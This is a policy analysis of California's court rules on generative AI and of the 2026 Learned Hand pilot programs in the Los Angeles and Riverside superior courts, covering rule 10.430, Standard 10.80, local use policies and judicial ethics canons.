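# California's court rules on generative AI and the 2026 Learned Hand pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside

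## What the Los Angeles and Riverside courts are testing

In February 2026, California's superior courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties began testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarizes case files, writes research memos and can draft rulings. Superior courts are the state's trial courts, one for each county, and the one in Los Angeles is the largest trial court in the United States. Learned Hand is generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. It shares its name with the company that makes it and with a twentieth-century federal judge.

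California had set rules for generative AI in its courts before either test began. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted rule 10.430, in force since September 1, 2025. It requires every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The council's separate guidance for judges deciding cases, Standard 10.80, is worded as recommendations. Whether the two tests fit these rules depends first on who uses Learned Hand, on which cases, and how much of a ruling it writes. Los Angeles officials have given accounts of these facts that are hard to reconcile.

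### How a judge decides a civil motion

A motion is a request for a ruling on some point in a case. A party may ask the judge to order the other side to hand over documents, or to grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. The party making the motion files a brief, usually with evidence attached. The opponent files an opposition, and the first party may then file a reply.

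In many courts, a research attorney, a lawyer employed by the court to analyze motions, is the first to work through these papers for the judge. San Luis Obispo Superior Court's job description, *Research Attorney*, says the attorney writes a memo that summarizes the background, analyzes the factual and legal issues and recommends an outcome, and may also draft tentative decisions and final orders. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court also write analyses of the motions on a judge's calendar. Judges were therefore receiving proposed outcomes from research attorneys long before AI could supply them.

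How much a judge relies on a memo depends on the people involved. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, writes that he threw out the work of some research attorneys and came to trust others. His last research attorney knew his views well enough to build her approach around them.

Many judges next issue a tentative ruling, a proposed decision released before the hearing that may change after argument. *Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts* (Konik, 2017) found that some counties issued none, some released long explanations the afternoon before the hearing, and some released short rulings days ahead. Judges and lawyers like the system because it focuses oral argument and avoids unnecessary hearings.

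Under one of the procedures open to courts in the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1308. Tentative rulings* (2026), the court must make its tentative ruling available by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing, and a party who wants to argue must give notice by 4 p.m. If nobody gives notice and the judge has not called for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the court's ruling without a hearing, as Merced Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* explains. Otherwise the parties argue, and the judge adopts, changes or abandons the tentative ruling and issues an order.

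If neither side contests a tentative ruling, the draft can therefore become the court's order with no check other than the judge's own review.

### What Learned Hand does with a motion

A user starts by uploading the case papers. In its March 18, 2026 announcement of its partnership with the Los Angeles court, Learned Hand promised preparation suited to the type of motion: an organized record, research, analysis, drafting and a citation check. Kralik, relying on the company's website, describes a program that maps the issues, structures the arguments and identifies the disputed facts. It then writes what the company calls a first draft of a tentative ruling or order. The tool can therefore do the research attorney's usual reading and memo and then draft the tentative ruling, while the judge still holds the hearing and decides the order.

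CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the fullest account of both pilots, reports that Learned Hand runs on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it) from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false information as fact. The typical courtroom example is a citation to a case that does not exist, and one Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 in the fall of 2025 for filing such citations. To address this problem, Learned Hand links its output to the source material in the case file and checks that output in several verification passes.

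The tool also draws on samples of a judge's own writing, but two news reports describe their use differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the samples help the tool "reach conclusions" as well as draft. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which summarizes that article, says they help it structure arguments and draft rulings. This could matter, because proposing outcomes that match how a judge tends to rule is less superficial than copying the judge's tone. Neither report explains the mechanism, and the difference may just be loose paraphrase.

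The court's chief spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., told the Times that research attorneys and law clerks have long given judges this kind of help. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, a former clerk at a federal appeals court, makes the same comparison and wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk. Kralik thinks the comparison fails because a research attorney works under one judge, who can train, ignore or reassign that person, whereas a single program would spread the same interpretation of the law, including any mistakes, to every courtroom that used it.

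### The two pilots side by side

The pilots have the same supplier and starting month but little else in common. Most of the facts below come from CalMatters; the end date and the types of civil motion come from KFI AM 640.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026 | Agreement signed February 2026 |
| Price | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Term | One year, into early 2027 | No term reported |
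| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Tasks, as the court describes them | Research, summaries of motions, help with drafting tentative rulings | Mainly research memos; no tentative rulings |
| Cases | Civil motions, such as summary judgment and approval of class-action settlements | Civil and probate (chiefly wills, estates and conservatorships) |
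| Wider use | Contract includes a roadmap for criminal, family and probate tests | No criteria set for expansion |

The difference in price is large even after adjusting for the number of users. Los Angeles is paying about $52,000 for each judge in the pilot, which also covers the judges' research attorneys, while Riverside is paying about $1,400 for each attorney. The two courts are probably buying different things. The Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with the supervising judge of the Los Angeles civil division, describes a tool that the court "is developing" under its contract. A roadmap for expanding into other divisions implies further development. Jason Galkin, who runs the Riverside court's administration, told CalMatters that his staff were "kicking the tires" to see whether the product helps them.

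Kralik objects to the Los Angeles arrangement for this reason. He argues that if the court is helping a private company refine its product, the company should be paying the court.

Riverside's pilot may grow. In emails that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed that the court begin with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes." He asked Sarah Hodgson, a Riverside executive, which motions caused the most trouble. About two weeks later, she named discovery motions (disputes about what evidence each side must hand over) and motions for attorney fees.

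### The dispute over live cases

The most disputed question about the pilots is whether Los Angeles judges have used Learned Hand on cases still before them. Public statements on this have changed over time, so their order matters.

The court and the company announced the partnership on March 18, about a month after it began. They said a select group of judges would get summaries, research, analysis and drafting help to prepare for and manage "cases before them," which sounds like pending cases. In the same announcement, David Slayton, the court's executive officer, described a narrower role of "administrative or research support," with no AI making judicial decisions. The Los Angeles Times reported that day that judges had started using the tool and had to review and edit its drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings. That requirement implies that judges might adopt the drafts. Most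 readers would have concluded that judges were already using the tool on real motions.

Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the civil division, gave a different impression three weeks later. In *No 'Horror' here*, an April 9 letter answering a critical column by Justice Arthur Gilbert, Riff (2026) described a tool that "might, someday" help judges and research attorneys with first drafts. He wrote that the court was still evaluating.

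On May 26 CalMatters published two statements from the court that are hard to reconcile. Slayton said the six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using Learned Hand to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said testing took place on motions judges had already decided, apart from any live case, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. CalMatters also reported that the contract permits tests on live cases. Neither court would tell its reporters whether plaintiffs know of any testing on their cases.

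In the June podcast interview, Riff disputed reports that Los Angeles judges were already writing orders with the tool. The Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) quotes him as replying "It is not true" to the fear that judges are drafting orders with generative AI.

Most of this evidence is consistent if judges and research attorneys are having the tool research and summarize closed motions and draft tentative rulings, then evaluating the results. Slayton would then have been describing the tasks and the spokesperson the cases, while Riff would have been denying that any of the drafts become real orders. The contract is also consistent with this explanation, since permission to test on live cases is not evidence that anyone has done it. Riff's denial would also be true if the tool were helping with tentative rulings in pending cases while judges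 wrote the orders themselves, because a denial about orders does not necessarily cover tentative rulings. The spokesperson's statement, if accurate and complete, rules out that use.

The March reports are harder to reconcile with the May statement. Either the Times mistakenly reported safeguards meant for later use as current practice, or the court restricted the test to closed motions during the spring. The spokesperson's timetable is also odd given the contract, under which the pilot ends in early 2027. If implementation is years away, the court is paying for a year of testing that ends well before any use in real cases.

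It is unclear from the statements whether any Los Angeles judge used the tool on a pending motion before May, or whether any has since. It is also unclear who picks the closed motions and whether judges are reviewing drafts for motions they decided themselves, which would be a rather different test from reviewing another judge's case. As late as August 28, Kralik described the court's side as still telling its critics that this was only a test.

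Riverside has attracted much less argument, perhaps because its attorneys do not use the tool for tentative rulings. Yet its pilot, the smaller of the two, may be closer to live litigation. CalMatters describes the Riverside attorneys as drafting memos "that help judges reach their decisions," which most naturally describes pending cases, and in its report only Los Angeles gives the assurance about motions already decided.

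### The workload argument

Court leaders defend the Los Angeles pilot mainly by pointing to the number of cases. Assistant Presiding Judge Ricardo Ocampo said civil filings rose from 170,000 in 2022 to 295,000 in 2025, or about 74 percent, and could reach about 355,000 in 2026 (Daily Journal, *Judges warn of mounting strain on California courts at defense counsel seminar*, 2026). Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia put the increase over the same three years at 67 percent (Pineda, *Beverly Hills Bar hosts civil court judges*, 2026), so the two may be counting slightly different things. With 154 or 155 judges on civil matters, the 2025 filings come to roughly 1,900 per judge. That figure somewhat overstates the burden, because debt collection suits, which Ocampo named among the causes of the increase, often end without a contested motion.

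The number of open cases in each courtroom is a better measure of a judge's workload. For unlimited civil cases, which involve larger claims, the Los Angeles average rose from 443 in December 2014 to 847 in December 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *'Almost every county is faster'* (2024). Riff (2025), in *Reflections on the civil division from the supervising judge*, reported that independent calendar courts, where one judge handles a case from the outset, had inventories of around 1,200 cases, up from perhaps 500 before the pandemic. Some of that increase came from personal injury cases, which the court was moving to these judges as it closed its special hub for them. Mandel (2025), in *The Independent Calendar Court experience*, writes from one of these courtrooms in Santa Monica, where a morning's calendar can include several motions and the wait for a discovery motion is often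 several months.

The argument for a drafting tool rather than more courtrooms rests largely on research attorneys' workload. Riff said in the podcast interview that their capacity drives the delay between filing a motion and getting it heard. The court's online reservation system gives each type of motion a weight based on the work it demands of the research attorney and the judge, as Advocate's *Get online, not in line* explained when the system was new. A lawyer's request to leave a case counts as "extra light" and a summary judgment motion as "extra heavy." If a tool cut the preparation time for heavy motions, the court could in principle hear more of them sooner.

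California courts spread research attorneys thinly. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a judge outside both pilots, reports having about 930 civil cases and one-third of a research attorney, who is shared with two other assignments. If those assignments were equally heavy, one attorney would be covering about 2,800 cases. Schwartz says a federal district judge may have about 350 cases and several law clerks. Riff gave no such ratio for Los Angeles, but he said the court would hire research attorneys, among other staff, if it had the money. He said the court's funding was about 9.8 percent below what its workload calls for and that it had 15 to 30 fewer judges than authorized.

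Riverside has similar shortages. Judge Francisco Navarro told the defense lawyers' seminar that the court had at times run short of clerks, court reporters and even jurors. It had 45 retired judges sitting in various departments, and civil judges had taken criminal trials nearing their deadlines.

Supporters of the pilots add that AI is about to make all this worse. Schwartz expects cheaper drafting to bring more lawsuits and motions, and Klapper says much the same. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, published in November 2026, reports the best evidence so far, from Stanford University researchers. They found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed during the year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. This does not establish that AI caused any of the suits, and both counties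 are hundreds of miles from Los Angeles and Riverside. Ocampo did not name AI among the causes of the increase in Los Angeles. At the same seminar, though, Judge James Rigali of Santa Barbara County complained that AI-written filings from people without lawyers burden court staff.

The figures strongly support the claim that the courts need help, but they are much weaker support for this particular kind of help. When Riff argued for automation in November 2025, his example was searching a file to see whether a plaintiff had properly served the defendant. He wanted machines to do such chores so that judges could spend their time on decisions that call for discretion. Drafting a summary judgment ruling is not that sort of chore. Whether automating it saves time depends on how long a judge needs to check the draft properly, which filing statistics don't measure.

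Kralik would instead pay for more judges and justices, at least 100 more by his estimate. Riff has doubts about that approach, writing that new courtrooms without new methods are like another lane on the 405 freeway, which soon jams as well. But new methods don't have to involve AI. Orange County sends discovery disputes to a quick informal conference before scheduling a formal hearing. Its presiding judge, Sheila Hanson, told the same seminar that about 91 percent of the disputes end there, and that the wait for a hearing has fallen by roughly 90 days in participating courtrooms.

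## Finding which rule applies to which user and task

A research attorney and a judge who type the same request into Learned Hand can be subject to different rules. The attorney must follow a binding policy, while a judge who makes the request as part of deciding a case has only recommendations on AI, along with the ethics code that applies to all judicial work. This difference comes from how four documents interact: rule 10.430, the model policy, each court's local use policy and Standard 10.80.

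### What rule 10.430 requires of courts

Rule 10.430 regulates courts, and each court's own use policy binds the people who work there. Every superior court, every Court of Appeal and the state Supreme Court had to adopt a generative AI policy by December 15, 2025, about two months before the pilots began, unless it banned the technology. If a research attorney pasted a sealed exhibit into a public chatbot, the attorney would violate the court's policy, but the court would violate the rule only if its policy failed to forbid this.

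A local use policy must cover generative AI use by court staff "for any purpose" and by judicial officers "for any task outside their ..." which roughly means anything other than deciding cases. Court staff includes employees, contractors, volunteers and anyone else working for or on behalf of the court, so research attorneys are covered and a software company's employees might be. Judicial officers include commissioners, temporary judges and retired judges who return to the bench on assignment.

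Under the text in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), every local use policy must:

- prohibit entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a public generative AI system;
- prohibit using generative AI to discriminate unlawfully against people or communities;
- require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct its errors;
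- require users to take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content;
- require a disclosure when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output;
- require compliance with other laws, court policies and professional conduct rules.

These are minimum requirements. An official comment on the rule confirms that a court may ban generative AI altogether, allow only certain tools or tasks, require approval before anyone uses it, or add provisions on subjects the rule doesn't cover. The rule does not require a court to publish its policy or send it to the Judicial Council, and it sets no penalty for failing to adopt one.

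The Judicial Council's Artificial Intelligence Task Force issued the model policy in February 2025 as a template for courts that would rather not write their own. A court can comply with the rule by copying the template's required sections or using substantially similar language. The template did not need the council's approval, so the task force can revise it faster than a rule of court can be amended.

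The February version, attached to the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), also has optional clauses. One prohibits users from submitting any document filed in a case to a public AI system, even one that anyone can already read at the courthouse. Others require users to get approval before using a public system, or limit them to public systems the court has approved.

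All of these approval clauses apply only to public generative AI systems, meaning those that let outsiders see the data a court enters or let that data be used to train AI. A court could adopt every clause and still let its staff use a private tool, bought under contract, for any task without approval. If Learned Hand is not a public system, the template's optional clauses would not require approval for it, and a court that wanted that requirement would have to write its own.

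### How much force Standard 10.80 has

Standard 10.80 applies when a judicial officer uses generative AI for a task within the adjudicative role. Its recommendations on confidentiality, discrimination, accuracy and harmful content closely match the rule's requirements, with "should" in place of "must." It is looser on disclosure, recommending only that judges consider whether to disclose. It goes further than the rule in one respect, because judges should verify AI material that others prepare on their behalf as well as material they produce themselves. The duty to obey other laws and the ethics code appears only as a reminder in the comment.

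Rule 1.5 in the Judicial Council of California's *California Rules of Court 2026* (2026) defines "must" as mandatory and "should" as expressing "a preference or a nonbinding recommendation." It describes standards as guidelines or goals that the council recommends. A judge who disregards Standard 10.80 therefore breaks no rule of court, though the same conduct might violate the ethics code.

In the April letter defending the pilot, Riff quoted Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, as saying that judicial officers "remain bound by Standard 10.80." That is wrong as worded, because the standard cannot bind them by its own force. Slayton may have meant only that it still applies to judges in the pilot, which is true whenever they use the tool to decide cases.

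Alternatively, the court may have made the recommendations mandatory through its own policy. The comment on rule 10.430 seems to allow that, and in the same statement Slayton said the court had adopted AI policies "for judges and staff." However, every local use policy must cover judges' administrative work, so the phrase would also fit a policy that meets only the minimum requirements, and Slayton did not claim that the court's policy was stricter.

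Slayton described the court's exploration of AI as limited to "administrative or research support for judicial officers," but the statement's citation of the standard implies that at least some of the judges' use is part of deciding cases. If their use were purely administrative, the binding local use policy would govern it and the standard would be irrelevant.

### How judges came to have a separate standard

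The task force separated judges' decisions from other court work early on. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero created it in May 2024 because of growing interest in generative AI and public concern about its effects on the courts. The Judicial Council of California's *Key Provisions of Generative AI Model Use Policy* lists its members as six judges and appellate justices, one practicing lawyer and one court executive.

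Courts were pursuing generative AI before the task force finished its work. Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025) reported that 38 of the state's courts already used it or planned to. The Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) records that in April 2025 a committee reviewing courts' requests for technology funding held back 20 projects with an AI component to check that they fit the task force's work.

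California Courts reported that when the task force presented the model policy in February 2025, task force member Justice Mary Greenwood described it as guidance for courts' daily, non-adjudicative duties. Guidance for judges deciding cases was to follow. It came in March, when the task force published drafts of rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80 together for comment.

The task force considered applying the rule to all of judges' AI use. It instead chose a standard for adjudicative work, so that judges could decide for themselves how to deal with the risks. It also rejected a rule that would have regulated AI use directly, without local policies, and one that would have imposed the model policy on every court. Courts differ in their technology staff and in what they want from AI, and the task force thought each should be able to write its own policy.

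The drafts drew 19 comments from courts, judges, law professors, lawyers, legal technology companies and others. Two commenters supported the proposal as written, six supported it with changes, five opposed it and six took no position.

Six commenters wanted to bar generative AI from adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. Another suggested keeping the provisions for judges but making them mandatory. Two judicial officers opposed adopting the rule and standard. One thought existing law and ethics rules were enough. The other wanted to ban AI in adjudicative work for now and write more detailed rules once the technology and guidance had developed. That officer also questioned adopting a standard before ethics guidance existed.

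The task force agreed that AI-drafted orders and opinions raised significant concerns, but it refused to ban them. In its June 2025 report to the Judicial Council of California, it said the ethics code was the better place to address those concerns and probably already prohibited judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions.

The task force also thought a ban would be hard to write. One commenter had proposed barring judges from using or relying on generative AI for "any task that may affect the substance of an adjudicative decision." The task force pointed out that this would rule out legal research tools from trusted publishers, and even a grammar checker built on a generative model. It thought a list of approved tools and uses would not work much better, because the same tool might be acceptable for correcting one paragraph and unacceptable for writing most of a document,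 and because the list would be hard to keep up to date in a rule of court.

This is a good argument against the commenter's wording, but a weaker one against a narrower ban. A rule that stopped judges from having AI write the first draft of a ruling would still allow research tools and grammar checkers. It would cover first drafts of tentative rulings, which are one of the main things Learned Hand offers. The drafters would still have had to define where editing ends and drafting begins. The task force had already struggled to draw a similar line in the draft disclosure rule, and dropped the phrase "substantial portion" after commenters asked how much AI text that meant.

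The difficulty of drawing lines does not explain why the rest of the standard is optional. The duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI material is almost identical in the two documents, and the task force made it mandatory for staff. The task force argued that judges should be treated differently because adjudicative work should be left to their discretion and the ethics code. How well that protects litigants depends on how clearly the code applies to AI drafting.

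The comments changed other parts of the proposal. Judge Karnow of the San Francisco Superior Court noticed that the March draft applied only to courts that permitted generative AI, so a court that had taken no position could have let its staff use AI without a policy. The final rule covers every court that "does not prohibit" generative AI.

The Los Angeles court warned that September 1 might be too soon for courts to install tools to enforce their policies, and suggested allowing six months. It added that large courts might find the proposal harder to implement because they had already gone so far in developing and using AI. The task force kept September 1 as the effective date but gave courts until December 15 to adopt a policy.

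Some commenters also proposed requirements on training, benchmarking, record-keeping, procurement and annual policy reviews. The task force left these out because its invitation to comment had not expressly covered them, but it said it would keep considering them. A court can therefore comply with rule 10.430 without testing AI tools before buying them or recording how its staff use them.

The Judicial Council adopted the rule and standard on July 18, 2025. Hill (2025), the task force's chair, noted in the slides for that meeting, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, that updates to the model policy were still to come.

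### The undefined "adjudicative role"

Whether a judge must follow the local use policy or only consider the standard depends on the meaning of "adjudicative role," which neither document defines. A joint subcommittee of the council's advisory committees for presiding judges and court executives, whose members would have to apply the distinction, asked for a definition.

The task force accepted that the term might seem vague but declined to define it, because a definition might conflict with other rules that use similar terms. The ethics code, for example, refers to "adjudicative duties" without defining them. The task force also reasoned that judges have discretion to decide whether a particular task is adjudicative and are best placed to do so.

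As a result, judges largely decide whether a binding policy or a recommendation covers their own use of AI. The answer is often obvious, as when a judge drafts a ruling on a pending motion, which is adjudicative, or a memo about courtroom supplies, which is not. It is less clear when a judge asks Learned Hand to sort next month's motions by difficulty so that the clerk can schedule the hearings. That is calendar management, but it requires a preliminary look at the merits and could affect how much attention each motion gets.

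The Los Angeles pilot is a borderline case. If testing is confined to closed motions, as the court told CalMatters, the judges have nothing left to decide in those cases. Reviewing a practice draft then looks more like evaluating software than adjudicating, so the local use policy would bind them. If a judge uses the tool on a pending motion, the weaker, nonbinding standard applies instead, even though that use has real consequences for litigants. Whether the pilot includes live cases is unresolved, so it is also unclear which rules apply.

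The wording also allows a judge to argue that evaluating draft rulings is adjudicative work even if the case is closed, because it takes the same legal judgment. The court could settle this by stating in its local use policy, or in written instructions for the pilot, that the policy's requirements apply to every judge who uses Learned Hand.

### What the local use policies contain

By March 2026, a majority of California's 58 superior courts had chosen to allow generative AI, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026). Two months later, CalMatters reported that a majority had a use policy, based on public records requests that 51 courts had answered. Neither report gives an exact count, but a majority means at least 30 courts. The rest may still be complying with the rule, since it allows courts to prohibit generative AI.

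Having a policy is also a weak indicator of how much a court uses AI. Only about a dozen of the 51 courts told CalMatters they were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

The Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025), which is outside the pilots, adopted its three-page policy under the rule on December 15, the deadline. As the rule requires, the policy covers generative AI use by staff for any purpose and by judicial officers outside their adjudicative role. Its main provisions closely follow the six required items.

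Its examples of generative AI include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis, the writing aid Grammarly, and the AI summaries in Google search. An attorney who relies on one of those summaries for court work must take reasonable steps to check it, as if the text had come from Learned Hand.

The Santa Barbara court adopted few of the model policy's optional clauses. Its policy requires users to turn off data collection by public AI systems where possible and to use strong passwords. The court left out the clause keeping filed documents out of public systems and the clauses requiring approval, so its staff need no permission under the policy to use a particular tool or to use AI for a particular task. The policy does not distinguish between summarizing a motion and drafting a ruling on it.

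A search for the Los Angeles and Riverside policies did not find the text of either. The only account of their contents it found is from CalMatters, which reports one provision: both policies require disclosure only if a motion, decision or other document is written entirely with generative AI. Neither court, then, requires more disclosure than the rule's minimum.

Taken literally, the word "decision" in the news summary would mean that the policies cover judges' rulings, which the rule does not require. The summary is weak evidence for that, especially since it also mentions motions, which parties write rather than courts. The policies' texts are worth checking, because a policy that covered rulings would bind judges where the standard only advises them.

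The public accounts of the two policies omit their exact adoption dates, whether either court requires approval for particular tools or tasks, and whether either goes beyond the rule on any subject other than disclosure. The courts had to adopt the policies by December 15, 2025, if they were allowing generative AI by then, and Slayton's statement confirms that Los Angeles had policies in place by the spring of 2026. If they comply with the rule, both policies cover at least court staff for all purposes and judges for non-adjudicative work.

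### A summary judgment motion, step by step

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor and sues the supermarket. The supermarket moves for summary judgment, arguing that no evidence shows its employees knew or should have known about the spill. The shopper's opposition includes an employee's deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) and medical records, some under seal.

The motion is pending, and both the judge and the research attorney have access to Learned Hand. The research attorney uses it to prepare a memo and then a draft tentative ruling, which the judge edits and signs.

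Neither court says it has gone this far, but the tool is designed for this kind of work, and the Los Angeles contract would allow it.

| Step | Who acts | What governs the use of AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the papers and request a summary | Research attorney | Local use policy | Binding |
| Write a memo recommending an outcome | Research attorney | Local use policy | Binding |
| Generate and correct a draft tentative ruling | Research attorney | Local use policy | Binding |
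| Review, edit and adopt the tentative ruling | Judge | Standard 10.80 | Recommended |
| Release the tentative ruling to the parties | Court, for the judge | Local use policy for staff work; Standard 10.80 for the judge | Mixed |
| Sign the final order | Judge | Standard 10.80 | Recommended |

The research attorney starts by uploading the motion, the opposition and the evidence. As court staff, the attorney must follow the local use policy, including its limits on what may go into a public AI system. Those limits matter from the first step because of the sealed medical records.

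Learned Hand returns a summary and some research, which the attorney uses to write a memo. The memo recommends denying the motion because the employee testified to walking past the spill 20 minutes before the fall. The local use policy still applies, even though recommending an outcome is close to deciding the case, because the exception for adjudicative work is only for judicial officers. Staff must follow the policy whatever the purpose of their work. The attorney must take reasonable steps to confirm that the employee gave that testimony and that the cases in the memo exist and support the recommendation.

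The memo stays inside the court, so the requirement to disclose AI-written works to the public does not apply. Nothing in Rule 10.430, the February model policy, or Santa Barbara's policy requires the attorney to tell the judge about the AI either. A judge could read the memo without knowing that software had found the key testimony. This is a serious gap, because a judge who knew might check the deposition more carefully.

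The attorney then has Learned Hand turn the memo into a draft tentative ruling and corrects the draft. The same policy applies, because the rule has no separate category for draft rulings. Unless the court has added its own restrictions, the attorney may use the tool for the draft on the same terms as for the summary.

Standard 10.80 applies once the draft reaches the judge. It covers a judicial officer "using generative AI." That phrase is more naturally read to include a judge who adopts an AI-assisted draft without ever opening the program, because the recommendation to verify material that others have prepared would make little sense if it applied only to judges who also used the tool themselves. Under this reading, the judge should take reasonable steps to verify the ruling, but can hardly follow that recommendation without knowing that AI was involved.

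The Los Angeles pilot requires judges to review and edit any AI draft before adopting it. This is stricter than the standard, which is not mandatory. KFI AM 640 also reported the requirement but did not specify whether it comes from the contract, the local use policy or instructions to the judges in the pilot, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a judge who ignored it.

The rules for staff and judges conflict when the court releases the ruling. If the research attorney had passed along Learned Hand's draft unchanged and the judge had adopted it verbatim, the ruling would consist entirely of AI output. The local use policy would require a disclosure if the text were treated as the attorney's work, but the judge would only have to consider whether to disclose if it were treated as the judge's ruling. Rule 10.430 does not settle which treatment prevails when staff produce a document that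 a judge then issues.

In its report to the Judicial Council of California, the task force acknowledged that courts might struggle to tell whether they had to disclose AI use in adjudicative material that a staff attorney had partly written. It did not want to impose AI requirements on judges' adjudicative work, so it could have made the two provisions match only by making disclosure optional for staff too. Instead, it kept the staff requirement but narrowed it to works that consist entirely of AI output, which makes conflicts less common. In the main version of the example, the ruling no longer consists entirely of AI output after the attorney's corrections and the judge's edits, so the rule's minimum requires no disclosure from anyone.

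The rules also treat attorneys and judges differently when a ruling contains an error. Suppose the ruling cites a case that does not exist, and neither the attorney nor the judge looked it up. The attorney has probably violated a binding policy, while the judge, who signed the ruling and could have changed it, has only failed to follow a recommendation. Santa Barbara's policy does not cover judges' adjudicative work, although it makes AI output "ultimately the responsibility of the person who authorizes or uses it," which seems to describe the judge. Any binding duty on the judge would have to come from the ethics code or other law.

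If the judge alone uploaded the papers and asked Learned Hand for the draft, rule 10.430 would not require a binding AI policy to cover any of those steps. That could happen in Los Angeles if the court extended the pilot to live cases, because its judges have their own access to the tool. In Riverside, only attorneys have access, so the local use policy covers every request to the software.

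## How much of a decision the tool may do

No California rule on AI specifies how much of a judge's ruling software may write. The main limit is in the state's *Code of Judicial Ethics*, which requires judges to decide cases personally but describes only the help they may take from other people. Senate Bill 574, enacted in September 2026, bars lawyers and arbitrators from delegating their work to generative AI but puts no such limit on judges.

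### The duty to decide personally

Under canon 3B(1) of the code, a judge must hear and decide every assigned matter unless disqualified. Under canon 3B(7), the judge must give each party a full right to be heard, and may consider only the evidence presented and facts that the law lets a court accept without proof. The judge may not look for other facts, online or elsewhere.

Canon 3B(7) also bars judges from discussing a pending case with outsiders when the parties are absent, but it lets them consult court personnel whose job is to help them decide, including research attorneys and courtroom clerks. The judge must make reasonable efforts to avoid learning facts from them that are not in the record, and "shall not abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter." In a criminal case, for example, the commentary allows a clerk to point out a technical defect in a proposed sentence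 but not to suggest that the defendant deserves a certain sentence.

Canon 2A requires judges to act at all times in a way that promotes public confidence in the judiciary's integrity and impartiality. A judge could check an AI draft line by line, reach an independent decision, and still have trouble under the canon if the parties had good reason to believe that software had decided the case.

This wording comes from an edition with amendments through 2016, but the Judicial Council's AI task force relied on the same duties in its June 2025 report to the council. The task force concluded that the canons "likely prohibit" judges from having generative AI decide issues or write their opinions. It thought few people would dispute that a judge should not ask ChatGPT to do either. It was less sure about using AI to research and outline legal arguments.

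How this applies to Learned Hand depends on what it means to write an opinion "for" a judge. If it means producing text that the judge adopts without serious work, the Los Angeles requirement to review and edit every draft should keep judges within the canons. If it means producing the first complete text, the task force was describing one of the tool's main features. The task force was also concerned about AI-drafted orders, so it was probably not thinking only of appellate opinions. It did not say how much editing would be enough.

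The canons also fit software awkwardly because the sentence about not abrogating responsibility applies to a judge's consultations with other judges and court personnel, and Learned Hand is neither. That probably doesn't matter if a judge lets the tool decide a motion outright, because canon 3B(1) would still require the judge to decide it. It might matter if the judge asks the tool which side should win and then thinks about the answer. The limits on consultation don't apply if that counts as legal research, but if it counts as asking for advice, the exception for court employees doesn't obviously cover it, and the commentary forbids judges to consult outside legal experts without the parties present.

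The canon is about communications between people, so treating the tool as research is the more natural reading. But research tools don't usually recommend a winner, and the comparison with a search engine is less convincing because the company describes its product as a clerk.

The code also limits how far heavy workloads can justify the pilots. Canon 3B(8) requires judges to handle cases promptly and efficiently, but its commentary puts fairness and patience first. A backlog is a good reason to look for better tools, but it would not excuse a judge who signed drafts after a quick skim.

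### The missing ethics guidance

The task force left the harder questions to the California Supreme Court's judicial ethics committees and expected guidance to follow. One of those committees, the Committee on Judicial Ethics Opinions (CJEO), advises judges on the code. As of September 2026, none of the titles on the list of CJEO's *Formal Opinions* concerned AI, including the two from that year. The committee also issues shorter, expedited opinions, but CJEO's *Past News and Announcements by Year* shows none on AI from 2023 through 2025.

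The California Judges Association publishes its own ethics opinions, which do not have the force of law. Its *Ethics Opinions & Updates* listed 82 of them in April 2026, none with AI in the title. The closest subjects were judges researching facts on the internet and support staff giving judges information about pending cases.

The Supreme Court could also amend the code. *Rule 9.81. Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Code of Judicial Ethics* (California Rules of Court, 2026), in force since August 1, requires a nine-member committee to meet at least once a year to consider changes. The committee needs the court's permission to seek public comment on a proposal, and the comment period normally lasts at least 45 days. An amendment begun late in 2026 would therefore probably not take effect before the Los Angeles pilot ends. An ethics opinion might come sooner, and any judge in the pilots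 could ask for one.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered an interim policy on generative AI for judges and court personnel in September 2025, and its Judicial Ethics Advisory Board issued *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* that December. Pennsylvania judges get more protection from discipline if they obtain and follow an advisory opinion on their own situation than if they only read the general guidance. California judges have neither general ethics guidance nor advisory opinions on AI, so a judge who wants to use Learned Hand on a pending motion has to work out the limits from canons about human assistants.

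### What Senate Bill 574 requires

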